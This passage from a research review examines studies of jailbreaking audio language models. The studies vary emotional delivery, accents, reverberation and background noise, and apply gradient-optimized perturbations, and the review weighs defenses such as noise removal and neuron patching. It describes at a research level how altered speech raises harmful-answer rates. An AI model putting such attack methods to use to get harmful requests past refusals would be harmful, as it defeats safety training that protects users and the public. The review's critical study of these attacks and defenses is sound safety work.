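These measurements don't show whether the model still recognizes harm in panicked speech. The probes and directions compare refusing with answering, and the results include no harmless requests spoken in the same ways. The results therefore can't distinguish a shift shared by all requests, which would only misplace a probe's threshold, from a weaker harm signal.

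Emotion can also move activations toward refusal. *EmoRSS* (2026) compared ordinary and emotionally worded versions of typed requests in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Emotional wording moved benign requests toward refusal, both in the activations and in the answers, but had no consistent effect on harmful ones. If panicked voices moved benign speech toward refusal and harmful speech away from it, the activations for the two would move closer together. This is a guess, because *EmoRSS* changed the wording of requests to text models, while the other study changed the voice.

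*AOR-Bench* (2026) tests whether models refuse spoken requests that only seem harmful. Qwen3-Omni refused 49.8% of these in a neutral voice, 44.5% in a happy one and 45.5% in a fearful one. Emotion slightly increased Gemini-2.5's refusals, from 65.8% in a neutral voice to 68.5% in a happy one and 67.3% in a fearful one. Faster speech made Gemini-2.5 refuse more and MiMo-V2-Omni refuse less. Delivery can therefore change how often models refuse harmless requests, though these changes are only a few points and differ in direction between models.

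### A larger study with much smaller effects

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*, tested ten models on all 520 AdvBench requests in six emotions. They kept the speaker's characteristics fixed and produced each non-neutral emotion at three intensities, making 8,320 recordings. At least three annotators checked that each recording sounded natural and matched the text. For the emotional recordings, all the annotators also had to agree on the emotion and its intensity.

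GPT-4o judged whether each answer followed the request and gave harmful information. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers for seven of the models, averaged over the three intensities.

| Model | Typed | Neutral | Happy | Sad | Fearful | Angry | Disgusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 2.31 | 1.54 | 1.99 | 2.76 | 1.47 | 1.15 | 2.11 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.96 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
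| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 2.88 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 1.03 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 1.15 | 3.27 | 4.68 | 3.14 | 4.62 | 8.01 | 5.58 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 1.35 | 3.08 | 3.98 | 2.82 | 2.89 | 2.76 | 4.81 |
| SALMONN-7B | 23.65 | 34.23 | 32.18 | 30.19 | 21.73 | 22.31 | 28.08 |
| SALMONN-13B | 48.46 | 72.88 | 71.15 | 72.56 | 72.88 | 70.77 | 81.03 |

For Qwen2-Audio, these results conflict with Qian and Li's on angry speech. The two studies roughly agree on neutral speech, with rates of 1.5% and 4.2%, but for angry speech Feng and colleagues found 1.15% and Qian and Li found 36.8%. Weaker acting can't explain the difference, because even if every harmful answer to angry speech in Feng and colleagues' study came from the most intense third of the recordings, the rate for that third would be only about 3.5%.

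Some other differences between the studies make their results harder to reconcile. Qian and Li's 50-token rule should have lowered their rates. Feng and colleagues also added a typed instruction to respond to the speech, and Yang and colleagues found that typed instructions can greatly increase Qwen2-Audio's harmful answers. The studies used different speech synthesizers and partly different requests, so Qian and Li's effect may depend on something particular to their recordings. Qian and Li haven't released their data or code, so this is hard to check.

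In the larger study, the clearest evidence that a speaker's emotion can affect how often a model responds harmfully comes from MiniCPM-o-2.6. It answered 3.27% of the 520 requests harmfully (about 17) when they were spoken neutrally and 16.92% (about 88) when they were spoken with intense anger. With mild or moderate anger, the rate stayed below 4%.

Feng and colleagues conclude that medium-intensity emotion often poses the greatest risk, but their evidence is weak. For each model, they examined only the emotion with the highest rate of harmful answers, and medium intensity had the highest rate in five of ten models. For DeSTA2.5-Audio, the difference between low and medium fear was a single answer. In SALMONN-13B, medium intensity was the safest, with 72.3% harmful answers against 88.1% for low and 82.7% for high.

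The annotators checked that a person could make out the words, but the models may not have understood them all. SALMONN-7B refused angry requests less often than neutral ones, with no refusal phrase in 91.3% of its answers to angry requests and 82.7% of its answers to neutral ones. But it also gave fewer harmful answers to angry requests, so many of the extra answers must have been harmless, perhaps because the model misunderstood the speech. Feng and colleagues didn't measure activations, so it is unclear whether anger weakened MiniCPM's harm signal or only its tendency to refuse.

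### Emotional wording, age and gender

In *StyleBreak* (AAAI 2026), Li, Zhou and colleagues varied emotional wording, emotional voice, and the speaker's age and gender. They tested 200 AdvBench requests on four models. Emotional voices reading the original words raised attack success by an average of 9.1 percentage points, with the largest increase in Ultravox.

Li and colleagues, unlike Qian and Li, found that emotional wording worked better overall than an emotional voice. But their rewriting also went further. They used GPT-4 to rephrase each request with hesitations and emotional remarks, which they note can hide the intent. A rewritten request may therefore be harder to recognize as harmful even in text. Rewriting alone raised attack success on typed requests from 1.1% to 8.9% in Qwen2-Audio and from 1.5% to 12.1% in another model, MERaLiON.

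They also added the changes one at a time, allowing three attempts per request.

| Model | Original speech | With rewritten wording | With varied voices as well | With voices chosen for each request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 10.0% | 15.3% | 17.2% | 30.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.0% | 7.0% | 9.6% | 22.2% |
| MERaLiON | 4.0% | 20.5% | 35.1% | 37.8% |
| Ultravox | 4.0% | 5.4% | 14.8% | 16.9% |

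In Qwen2-Audio, randomly varied voices added only 1.9 points to the effect of rewriting. This is closer to the small effects Feng and colleagues found than to the large ones Qian and Li found. The last column shows results with a small network that learned which combinations of wording and voice worked best for each request, so the increase there doesn't come from the voice alone.

Elderly voices had an average success rate 13.3 points higher than children's voices, and male voices 8.3 points higher than female ones. Li and colleagues suggest that models are less robust to low-pitched voices. But in Qian and Li's study, the panicked voice succeeded most often despite having a higher pitch than the neutral one, and the low-pitched commanding voice succeeded less often. The voices in *StyleBreak* also imitate clips of different people, so recording quality or speaking style could vary along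 with age and gender.

Li and colleagues didn't check whether the models recognized the words. They plotted final-layer activations for three models, and harmful and benign requests overlapped more in speech than in text. Like the earlier final-layer plots of LLaMA-Omni and Qwen-Audio, these plots may simply reflect the refusal rates.

### Typed and spoken requests in six languages

Before their fine-tuning study, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2025) compared languages and accents in *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs*. They translated AdvBench into five languages, gave the requests to five models as text and as synthetic speech, and used Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers. They also asked the models 100 ordinary spoken questions in each language to check their general understanding.

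| Language | Harmful answers, typed | Harmful answers, spoken | Ordinary spoken questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.38% | 2.02% | 90.4% |
| French | 3.53% | 4.79% | 58.0% |
| Spanish | 3.15% | 5.44% | 65.8% |
| Italian | 4.07% | 6.54% | 65.0% |
| Portuguese | 6.13% | 6.29% | 62.2% |
| German | 3.92% | 12.31% | 63.2% |

The spoken rate in the abstract is 3.1 times the typed rate, but that figure is for German alone. Across all six languages, the rates average 6.23% for speech and 3.86% for text, a ratio of 1.6. In English, the rate is slightly higher for text than for speech.

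Within each language, the typed and spoken requests use the same translation, so differences in translation cannot explain a gap between them. In German, all five models gave harmful answers more often when the request was spoken. MERaLiON's rate rose from 4.42% to 20.67%, and DiVA's from 0.58% to 10.00%. But all five received the same recordings, so an oddity in the German voices could have affected every model.

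The models did worse on ordinary questions in French than in German, yet the gap between typed and spoken harmful requests was much smaller in French, so poor understanding doesn't obviously explain the German result. Roh and colleagues suggest that safety training on text doesn't cover speech and that small recognition errors let harmful requests through. They didn't measure activations, so the harm signal may weaken in spoken German, or it may stay intact but no longer lead to refusal.

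### Two kinds of accented speech

Roh and colleagues also tested English requests in what they call natural and synthetic accents, although both come from speech synthesizers. The natural accents use voices trained on accented English from places such as Kenya, Singapore and Australia. The synthetic accents use voices built for other languages, such as Japanese or Arabic, to read English text.

The rate of harmful answers averaged 2.54% for the natural accents, close to the 2.02% for American English. Roh and colleagues give 11.42% for the synthetic accents, though the seven they list average 12.8%. The rate was 18.65% for the Arabic voice and 19.33% for the Japanese one, but only 2.78% for the Chinese one, so using a voice built for another language doesn't always weaken refusals.

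A Japanese voice reading English may replace or drop sounds that Japanese lacks, so some words may be hard to recognize. Roh and colleagues measured recognition errors only for natural accents, which barely affected refusals, and only after adding effects such as reverberation. The high rates for some synthetic accents could come from partly garbled words, and they are weak evidence of how models treat people with Japanese or Arabic accents.

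### Reverberation and echo

Sound distortion has a much larger effect. Roh and colleagues added an echo (a single delayed repetition) or reverberation (many overlapping reflections that blur the sound). The reverberation imitated an ordinary room, a railway environment or a resonant guitar. They ran the altered speech through Whisper-large-v3 to measure the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the request.

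The harmful-answer rates below are averages of the five models' individual rates, because some of the averages printed in the paper are really increases.

| Sound | English word errors | English harmful answers | German word errors | German harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | – | 2.0% | – | 12.3% |
| Echo | 9.3% | 2.5% | 14.2% | 28.5% |
| Guitar reverberation | 16.2% | 17.6% | 35.1% | 41.6% |
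| Room reverberation | 37.7% | 27.7% | 75.4% | 32.1% |
| Railway reverberation | 47.6% | 28.4% | 63.1% | 33.0% |

In English, harmful answers rise with word errors. In German, they peak with the guitar reverberation and are less common in the settings that cause more errors. Moderate distortion may weaken refusals while leaving the request understandable, and heavier distortion may start to hide the request itself. Consistent with this, room reverberation cut Ultravox's rate of harmful answers from 19.1% to 7.3% for the Arabic voice reading English, which may already have been hard to understand.

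The most natural explanation for the increases in harmful answers is that the model recognizes enough of the request to answer it, but the blurred words produce a weaker harm signal, so it fails to refuse. A probe would be needed to confirm this. Simple mishearing is a poor explanation because it should lower the rate of harmful answers, as it seems to have done with Spirit LM.

The word error rates were measured with Whisper-large-v3, but the tested models use different versions of Whisper and may have recognized the speech better or worse. For Kenyan-accented speech with room reverberation, Whisper-large-v3 averaged a word error rate of 101%, which is possible because added words count as errors. Yet MERaLiON gave harmful answers to 61.25% of the same requests, up from 4.00% without reverberation. Either MERaLiON recognized far more of the speech than Whisper-large-v3 did, or a few very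 bad transcripts inflated the average, or the judge flagged answers that weren't harmful. For example, it might flag an answer that only repeats a harmful request. Roh and colleagues checked the judge against human labels on 50 answers in each language, but those answers came from the echo test.

Some of the reported numbers also look like copying errors. For a simulated whisper in Spanish, four of the five models have the same rates, to two decimal places, as for railway reverberation. Reverberation raises the rates in every model and both languages in the table, so the general finding is probably sound. However, small differences between effects or models aren't reliable.

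A defensive prompt helped much less with reverberant speech than similar prompts did with clear speech in other studies. Roh and colleagues gave four models written instructions to refuse harmful requests, with examples, in the language of the speech. For German with guitar reverberation, the rate of harmful answers fell from 44.7% to 30.5% in MERaLiON and from 47.8% to 30.4% in Ultravox, but only from 57.8% to 52.3% in Qwen2-Audio. In MiniCPM-o-2.6, it rose from 22.9% to 25.4%. If the models had clearly detected the harm but failed to refuse, the prompt should have helped more. This also hints that reverberation weakens the harm signal, although the models may have followed instructions less reliably in German. Testing the same prompt on clear German speech would help separate the two explanations.

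## Noise and optimized changes to the sound

Background noise, reverberation, and edits to pitch or speed change a recording in the same way whichever model receives it. Someone with access to a model's weights can compute a change that makes that model likely to comply, using gradients, which measure how each small change to the sound would affect the output. Ordinary edits greatly increase harmful answers in some models and reduce them in others, but computed changes are far more powerful. In one study, they made Qwen2-Audio comply with 79% of harmful requests, while random noise had no such effect.

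### Background noise, pitch and speed

In *Jailbreak-AudioBench*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used a synthetic voice to read 4,700 harmful questions aloud, then made 20 edited versions of each recording. The edits included changing the noise, pitch and speed, making the first second louder, varying the intonation, imitating celebrities, and adding laughs or screams. They counted an answer as harmful if it had more than 50 words and Llama Guard 3 flagged it.

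The table's rates for the 2,497 openly harmful questions are calculated from the changes the paper reports. GPT-4o-Audio received only 262 of these questions.

| Model | Unedited | Crowd noise | Machine noise | White noise | Slower | Faster | Higher pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLSP | 47.5% | 48.3% | 48.2% | 47.3% | 50.3% | 44.9% | 45.1% |
| SpeechGPT | 14.1% | 7.6% | 8.6% | 13.7% | 13.3% | 14.3% | 0.5% |
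| Qwen2-Audio | 16.8% | 9.1% | 10.7% | 12.2% | 12.4% | 17.9% | 13.6% |
| SALMONN-7B | 31.4% | 47.5% | 51.7% | 38.4% | 44.7% | 45.7% | 40.2% |
| SALMONN-13B | 31.3% | 58.9% | 59.9% | 53.6% | 48.1% | 8.4% | 55.4% |
| VITA-1.5 | 3.7% | 8.1% | 3.9% | 4.1% | 5.9% | 3.2% | 8.1% |
| R1-AQA | 12.6% | 11.0% | 10.4% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 14.6% | 14.1% |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 18.2% | 20.1% | 17.1% | 13.9% | 19.8% | 16.0% | 26.1% |
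| GPT-4o-Audio | 0.7% | 1.5% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 1.1% | 2.2% | 1.9% |

The edits affected the two SALMONN models most. In the 13-billion-parameter version, 18 of the 20 edits increased harmful answers, and machine noise nearly doubled them. But in Qwen2-Audio, 19 of the 20 edits reduced harmful answers. No edit got more than six harmful answers out of 262 from GPT-4o-Audio.

The table's 14.3-point increase in SALMONN-7B's rate with faster speech looks wrong, because faster speech lowered the rate on the less explicit questions and cut SALMONN-13B's by 22.9 points. If the paper dropped a minus sign, the correct figure is 17.1%. The stated noise level also can't be right, because it would make the noise a thousand times as powerful as the voice, and the models could hardly have answered the questions. The noise was probably much quieter than the speech.

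Making the first second of the recording louder raised the 7-billion-parameter SALMONN's rate to between 45.8% and 52.8%, about as much as machine noise did. This edit leaves every word in place, so mishearing doesn't explain SALMONN's increases well. The increases may also have little to do with refusal, since SALMONN's backbone had no safety training. If an edit makes SALMONN write longer answers, more of them will pass the 50-word minimum. Cheng and colleagues don't count refusals separately, so their results can't rule this out.

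In Jailbreak-AudioBench, adding screams lowered Qwen2-Audio's rate of harmful answers from 16.8% to 13.1%, and adding laughs lowered it to 12.4%. Qian and Li, by contrast, found that the model answered harmfully far more often when the voice was panicked. An added scream isn't the same as a request spoken in panic, but the Jailbreak-AudioBench results are further reason to doubt that intense vocal emotion generally weakens Qwen2-Audio's refusals.

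### Activations of the edited recordings

Cheng and colleagues used t-SNE to plot activations from three models. In all three audio encoders, recordings clustered by type of edit. In Qwen2-Audio's backbone, the recordings clustered by content from about layer 8, and by layer 31 the edited recordings lay close to the originals. In SALMONN-7B, the recordings still clustered by edit at layer 31. MiniCPM-o-2.6 was in between. Cheng and colleagues conclude that a model resists edits to the extent that its backbone removes the differences the edits cause.

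This explanation fits the ranking of the three models but not Qwen2-Audio's behavior. Crowd noise cut its rate of harmful answers from 16.8% to 9.1%. If the backbone had removed the effect of the noise, the rate should have stayed about the same. Billa's probes also showed that information about the voice survives to layer 31.

Separate clusters don't predict whether an edit will increase or decrease harmful answers either. In SALMONN-7B, activations for questions with edited intonation clustered apart from those for the originals, yet the edits cut harmful answers from 31.4% to between 3.8% and 6.4%. Because the plots contain only harmful questions, they can show that an edit moved the activations, but not whether harmful and benign requests became harder to tell apart.

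### Many versions of the same request

An audio edit that reduces harmful answers on average can still make a model give a harmful answer to a request it normally refuses. Cheng and colleagues combined edits to make 32 versions of each of 262 questions, and counted a question as a success if any version got a harmful answer. The success rate rose from 13.3% to 48.8% for Qwen2-Audio, from 31.6% to 85.1% for SALMONN-7B, and from 0.7% to 8.4% for GPT-4o-Audio.

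They didn't play the unedited recording 32 times for comparison, so some of these increases may come from repetition alone, as with Qian and Li's six deliveries. For GPT-4o-Audio, 32 independent attempts, each with a 0.7% chance of success, would succeed at least once on about 20% of the questions. That is more than twice the observed rate, so the result is weak evidence that editing the sound made the model less safe.

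*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) applied 480 random combinations of audio changes to requests recorded by people. No single combination got Gemini Flash or Gemini Pro to give harmful answers to more than 4% of the requests. Combinations built by hand reached only 5% on Flash and 8% on Pro, so repeated random variation seems to find rare failures specific to individual requests.

Defenses against repeated edits vary a lot in strength. Feng and colleagues tested ten open models and found that trying 20 altered versions of each recording raised the average rate of harmful answers from 7.1% to 22.3%. The alterations included noise, tempo, pitch, reverberation and added silence. Their defensive system prompt lowered the rate to 2.2%, while VoiceShield lowered it only to 18.9%. The prompt's success suggests that the models could still recognize many of the altered requests as harmful, although general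 caution probably explains part of the drop.

### Changes computed from the model

In *SPIRIT*, Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025) studied optimized changes to speech in order to defend against them. They used 246 harmful requests in three synthetic voices and altered each recording to make a compliant answer more likely. The altered recordings succeeded 79.5% of the time on Qwen2-Audio and 91.7% on LLaMA-Omni. Neither model complied with any of the requests as text, clean speech, or speech with random noise.

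LLaMA-Omni's zero attack success rate on clean speech is surprising, since the model gave harmful answers to most plain spoken requests in JALMBench. The rate was probably zero because Djanibekov and colleagues counted an attack as successful only when the model produced the intended compliant response, which excludes harmful answers that begin differently. The increase from zero to 91.7% therefore probably overstates how much harm the changes to the sound added in this model.

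Some of the answers counted as successes were also harmless. When asked for a book that promotes illegal drugs, Qwen2-Audio agreed and then summarized *The Great Gatsby*. Djanibekov and colleagues report that both models sometimes complied before refusing, and they counted those answers as successes. The 79.5% success rate is better evidence that the changes to the sound affect how an answer begins than that they produce useful harmful information.

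The comparison with random noise shows that the pattern of the change matters, but it isn't quite fair because the random noise used in the safety test interfered less with speech recognition. Whisper got an average of 10.9% of the words wrong in the recordings altered for Qwen2-Audio, but only about 1.3% in those with random noise. Louder random noise caused 11.8% word errors, close to the rate for the computed changes, but Djanibekov and colleagues don't report whether it made the models comply with harmful requests.

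### Transcripts of the altered sound

Whisper tended to get the dangerous words wrong, transcribing "bomb" as "van" in one altered recording. If Qwen2-Audio makes the same mistake, it has less harmful content to detect, and a failure to refuse wouldn't mean that it recognized the harm and ignored it. An answer about bombs wouldn't prove that it heard the word correctly, because Qwen2-Audio's printed answers open by repeating the request. Once the altered sound has produced that opening, the model can continue from its own words.

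Mishearing can't be the whole explanation, though. Whisper made errors in 16.7% of the words in requests about drugs and only 6.0% in requests about firearms, but the attack worked about equally well on both, at 75% and 77%.

Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins (2025), in *I am bad*, looked more closely at how a model might interpret optimized audio. They gave SALMONN-7B typed prompts that it normally refused, each with an unrelated audio clip, such as a piano song or a boy asking about the highest mountain in the world. They had altered the clips to make the model write derogatory sentences. As in the experiments that paired typed questions with silence or noise, the harmful request was only in the text.

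SALMONN-7B has two audio encoders, Whisper for speech and BEATs for other sounds. Gupta and colleagues recorded Whisper's transcript and BEATs's labels while they altered each clip. The song's only words were "Perfect Love", but partway through the alterations Whisper transcribed it as "I'm a bigot man!" BEATs began to include "speech" among its most likely labels, although people couldn't make out any new words. Many of the other transcripts were also hostile and in the first person, and the attack often worked best when the transcripts were most unpleasant. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the sound gives the model a toxic persona, which it then continues in its answers.

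Hidden toxic speech may help the attack, but the paper's own results show that it isn't necessary. The transcript of the most effective version of the song was an innocent phrase, "I'm thinking about it", repeated. When the changes were kept too small to hear, Whisper still transcribed the clips correctly, but the attack still worked. An inaudible change to the mountain clip got toxic answers to 56.7% of the prompts, compared with 33.3% for an unrestricted change to the same clip.

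The transcripts are also only indirect evidence about the model, because SALMONN's backbone receives the encoders' vectors after a Q-Former has compressed them, not the words that Whisper's decoder would write. And since the goal was to produce derogatory sentences, a hostile transcript may reflect that goal more than a general way of defeating refusals. In *SPIRIT*, where the goal was compliance with a spoken request, the transcripts mostly stayed close to the original words.

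These results show a weakness in cascades used as a safety check. A filter that reads a transcript would flag "I'm a bigot man!" but not the inaudible versions.

### Re-recording and filtering

Gupta and colleagues tested nine altered clips after ordinary processing. They played the clips through a speaker in a quiet room and recorded them on a phone. In separate tests, they removed noise, filtered out high and low frequencies, or silenced short stretches.

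| Processing | Average share of prompts with toxic answers |
|---|---|
| None | 30.0% |
| Frequency filter | 31.5% |
| Short silences | 22.8% |
| Noise removal | 20.6% |
| Playback and re-recording | 12.8% |

Re-recording weakened the attacks most, especially the inaudible change to the mountain clip, whose success rate fell from 56.7% to 13.4%. Gupta and colleagues say that many of the attacks remain considerable, but unoptimized random noise also got toxic answers to 8% of the prompts. With only 60 prompts, 12.8% is about eight successes and 8% is about five. Much of the effect that remains after re-recording could come from playing SALMONN any strange sound. Real rooms are also usually noisier than the one in this test.

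The computed changes used against Qwen2-Audio also depend on fine structure. *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?* tested another method on 520 requests and raised Qwen2-Audio's rate of harmful answers from 0.8% to 76.7%. The researchers then divided the added signal into eight frequency bands and removed one at a time, leaving the speech itself unchanged. Without the highest band, the rate fell to 5.4%. Keeping only a single band, whichever it was, also brought the rate close to zero. Making the whole added signal slightly quieter had little effect. The attack seems to need most of its parts together, which would explain why playing it through a speaker weakens it so much.

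### Restoring refusal by changing neurons

Djanibekov and colleagues assumed that an altered recording acts mainly through a minority of especially sensitive neurons, individual units in the feed-forward layers. To find these, they ran the clean and altered versions of each recording and calculated how much each neuron's activation differed on average:

$$\Delta A_i = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{n=1}^{L}\left|A_i^{\text{altered}}(n) - A_i^{\text{clean}}(n)\right|,$$

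where $L$ is the number of positions. They ranked the neurons by this difference and tried three ways of changing the highest-ranked ones. Activation patching replaces their activations with those from the clean recording. Bias addition adds 1 to each activation, and pruning sets each one to zero.

The table gives results for Qwen2-Audio. The third column is the share of altered recordings that didn't get a compliant answer. The last two columns give a chat score out of 10 and the word error rate on clean read speech, which measure how well the model performs in ordinary use.

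| Defense | Neurons changed | Attacks stopped | Chat score | Word errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.5% | 6.77 | 2.64% |
| Remove noise from the audio | – | 99.2% | 6.28 | 3.40% |
| Add light white noise | – | 97.6% | 5.96 | 7.25% |
| Patching in the encoder | 10% | 99.9% | 6.41 | 2.86% |
| Bias in the encoder | 0.1% | 100% | 5.97 | 85.93% |
| Pruning in the encoder | 1% | 99.6% | 6.49 | – |
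| Patching in the backbone | 5% | 96.3% | 6.80 | 3.15% |
| Patching in the backbone | 20% | 99.1% | 6.83 | 3.66% |
| Bias in the backbone | 20% | 97.4% | 5.83 | – |
| Pruning in the backbone | 20% | 90.4% | 5.64 | – |

Patching in the backbone looks best, since it stopped nearly all the attacks without lowering the chat score. Bias addition in the encoder stopped every attack, but it left the model unable to transcribe 86% of the words in clear speech. The defense score counts meaningless answers as safe, so it doesn't separate them from real refusals.

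A more serious problem is that the patching results describe two different systems. Djanibekov and colleagues measured attacks stopped using replacement activations from the original clean recording, which a real defender wouldn't have. They measured chat quality and word errors using activations from a denoised version of the incoming audio. They did this to separate the effect of patching from that of the noise-removal tool, but as a result nobody has measured how many attacks the usable version stops.

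Patching with noise-removed audio would probably stop most attacks. Noise removal alone stopped 99.2%, so its output must be close enough to clean speech for Qwen2-Audio to handle safely. Patching's main advantage over noise removal would then be better answers to ordinary requests, and the chat score rises from 6.28 to 6.80. Patching would take about three times the computation, plus the computation needed to remove the noise.

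Noise removal was much less effective in Gupta and colleagues' test, where it lowered the average attack success rate only from 30.0% to 20.6%. The two studies used different models and types of attack, so the 99.2% figure may not hold elsewhere. Djanibekov and colleagues also say their defense withstands an attacker with full access to the model, but they computed the altered recordings against the undefended model. An attacker who knew about the defense could take it into account when computing the changes, and the paper doesn't test that.

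### Where the disturbance acts

Every effect of the altered sound passes through the encoder, so replacing all the encoder's activations with clean ones would necessarily restore the model's normal behavior. But patching only 5% of the encoder's neurons stopped 99.3% of the attacks, and choosing the most sensitive neurons worked better than choosing at random. The disturbance therefore depends heavily on a minority of neurons in both the encoder and the backbone.

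*Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?* patched one layer at a time in Qwen2-Audio, but this didn't establish any one layer as the cause of the attack. An effect that travels through many layers can be blocked at several of them, so blocking it at one layer doesn't show that the attack happens there.

Successful patching is also weak evidence about the harmfulness signal, because the replacement activations come from a clean recording of the same harmful request. They can restore the words, the model's recognition of harm, its tendency to refuse, or all three, and refusal would return in each case. Using activations from a clean benign request instead would help separate these possibilities. If the model still refused the altered request, the harm information must have survived outside the patched neurons.

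Pruning is more informative because it adds nothing from the clean recording. Setting 1% of the encoder's neurons to zero stopped 99.6% of the attacks, and the chat score fell only to 6.49. If most of the resulting answers were real refusals, the altered recordings must still have contained enough information to recognize the requests as harmful, and the most disturbed neurons were interfering with that recognition. The same reasoning applies to noise removal. But Djanibekov and colleagues don't report how many of the answers were refusals, so some could be confused or irrelevant.

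A harmfulness probe could test this directly, but a limited search of 2026 preprints found no study that had run one on speech with optimized changes. *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?* again has the closest measurement. It recorded how far the average activation over the audio moved when each frequency band was removed from the added signal. Larger movements were associated with failed attacks, and the association strengthened with depth, from a coefficient of 0.63 at the projector's output to 0.93 at layer 30. That fits a disturbance that matters more as the backbone processes the speech. But the measurement gives only the distance moved, not the direction, so a large movement could reflect a change in harmfulness, in refusal, or in something unrelated to either.

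A probe study would need to apply optimized changes to benign requests as well as harmful ones. Altered and clean recordings are so easy to tell apart in Qwen2-Audio that a probe trained on altered harmful speech and clean benign speech could score perfectly without detecting harm. If a probe trained only on clean requests gave high scores to altered harmful speech and low scores to altered benign speech, that would show that the attack had left the harm signal readable and disrupted something between that signal and the refusal.
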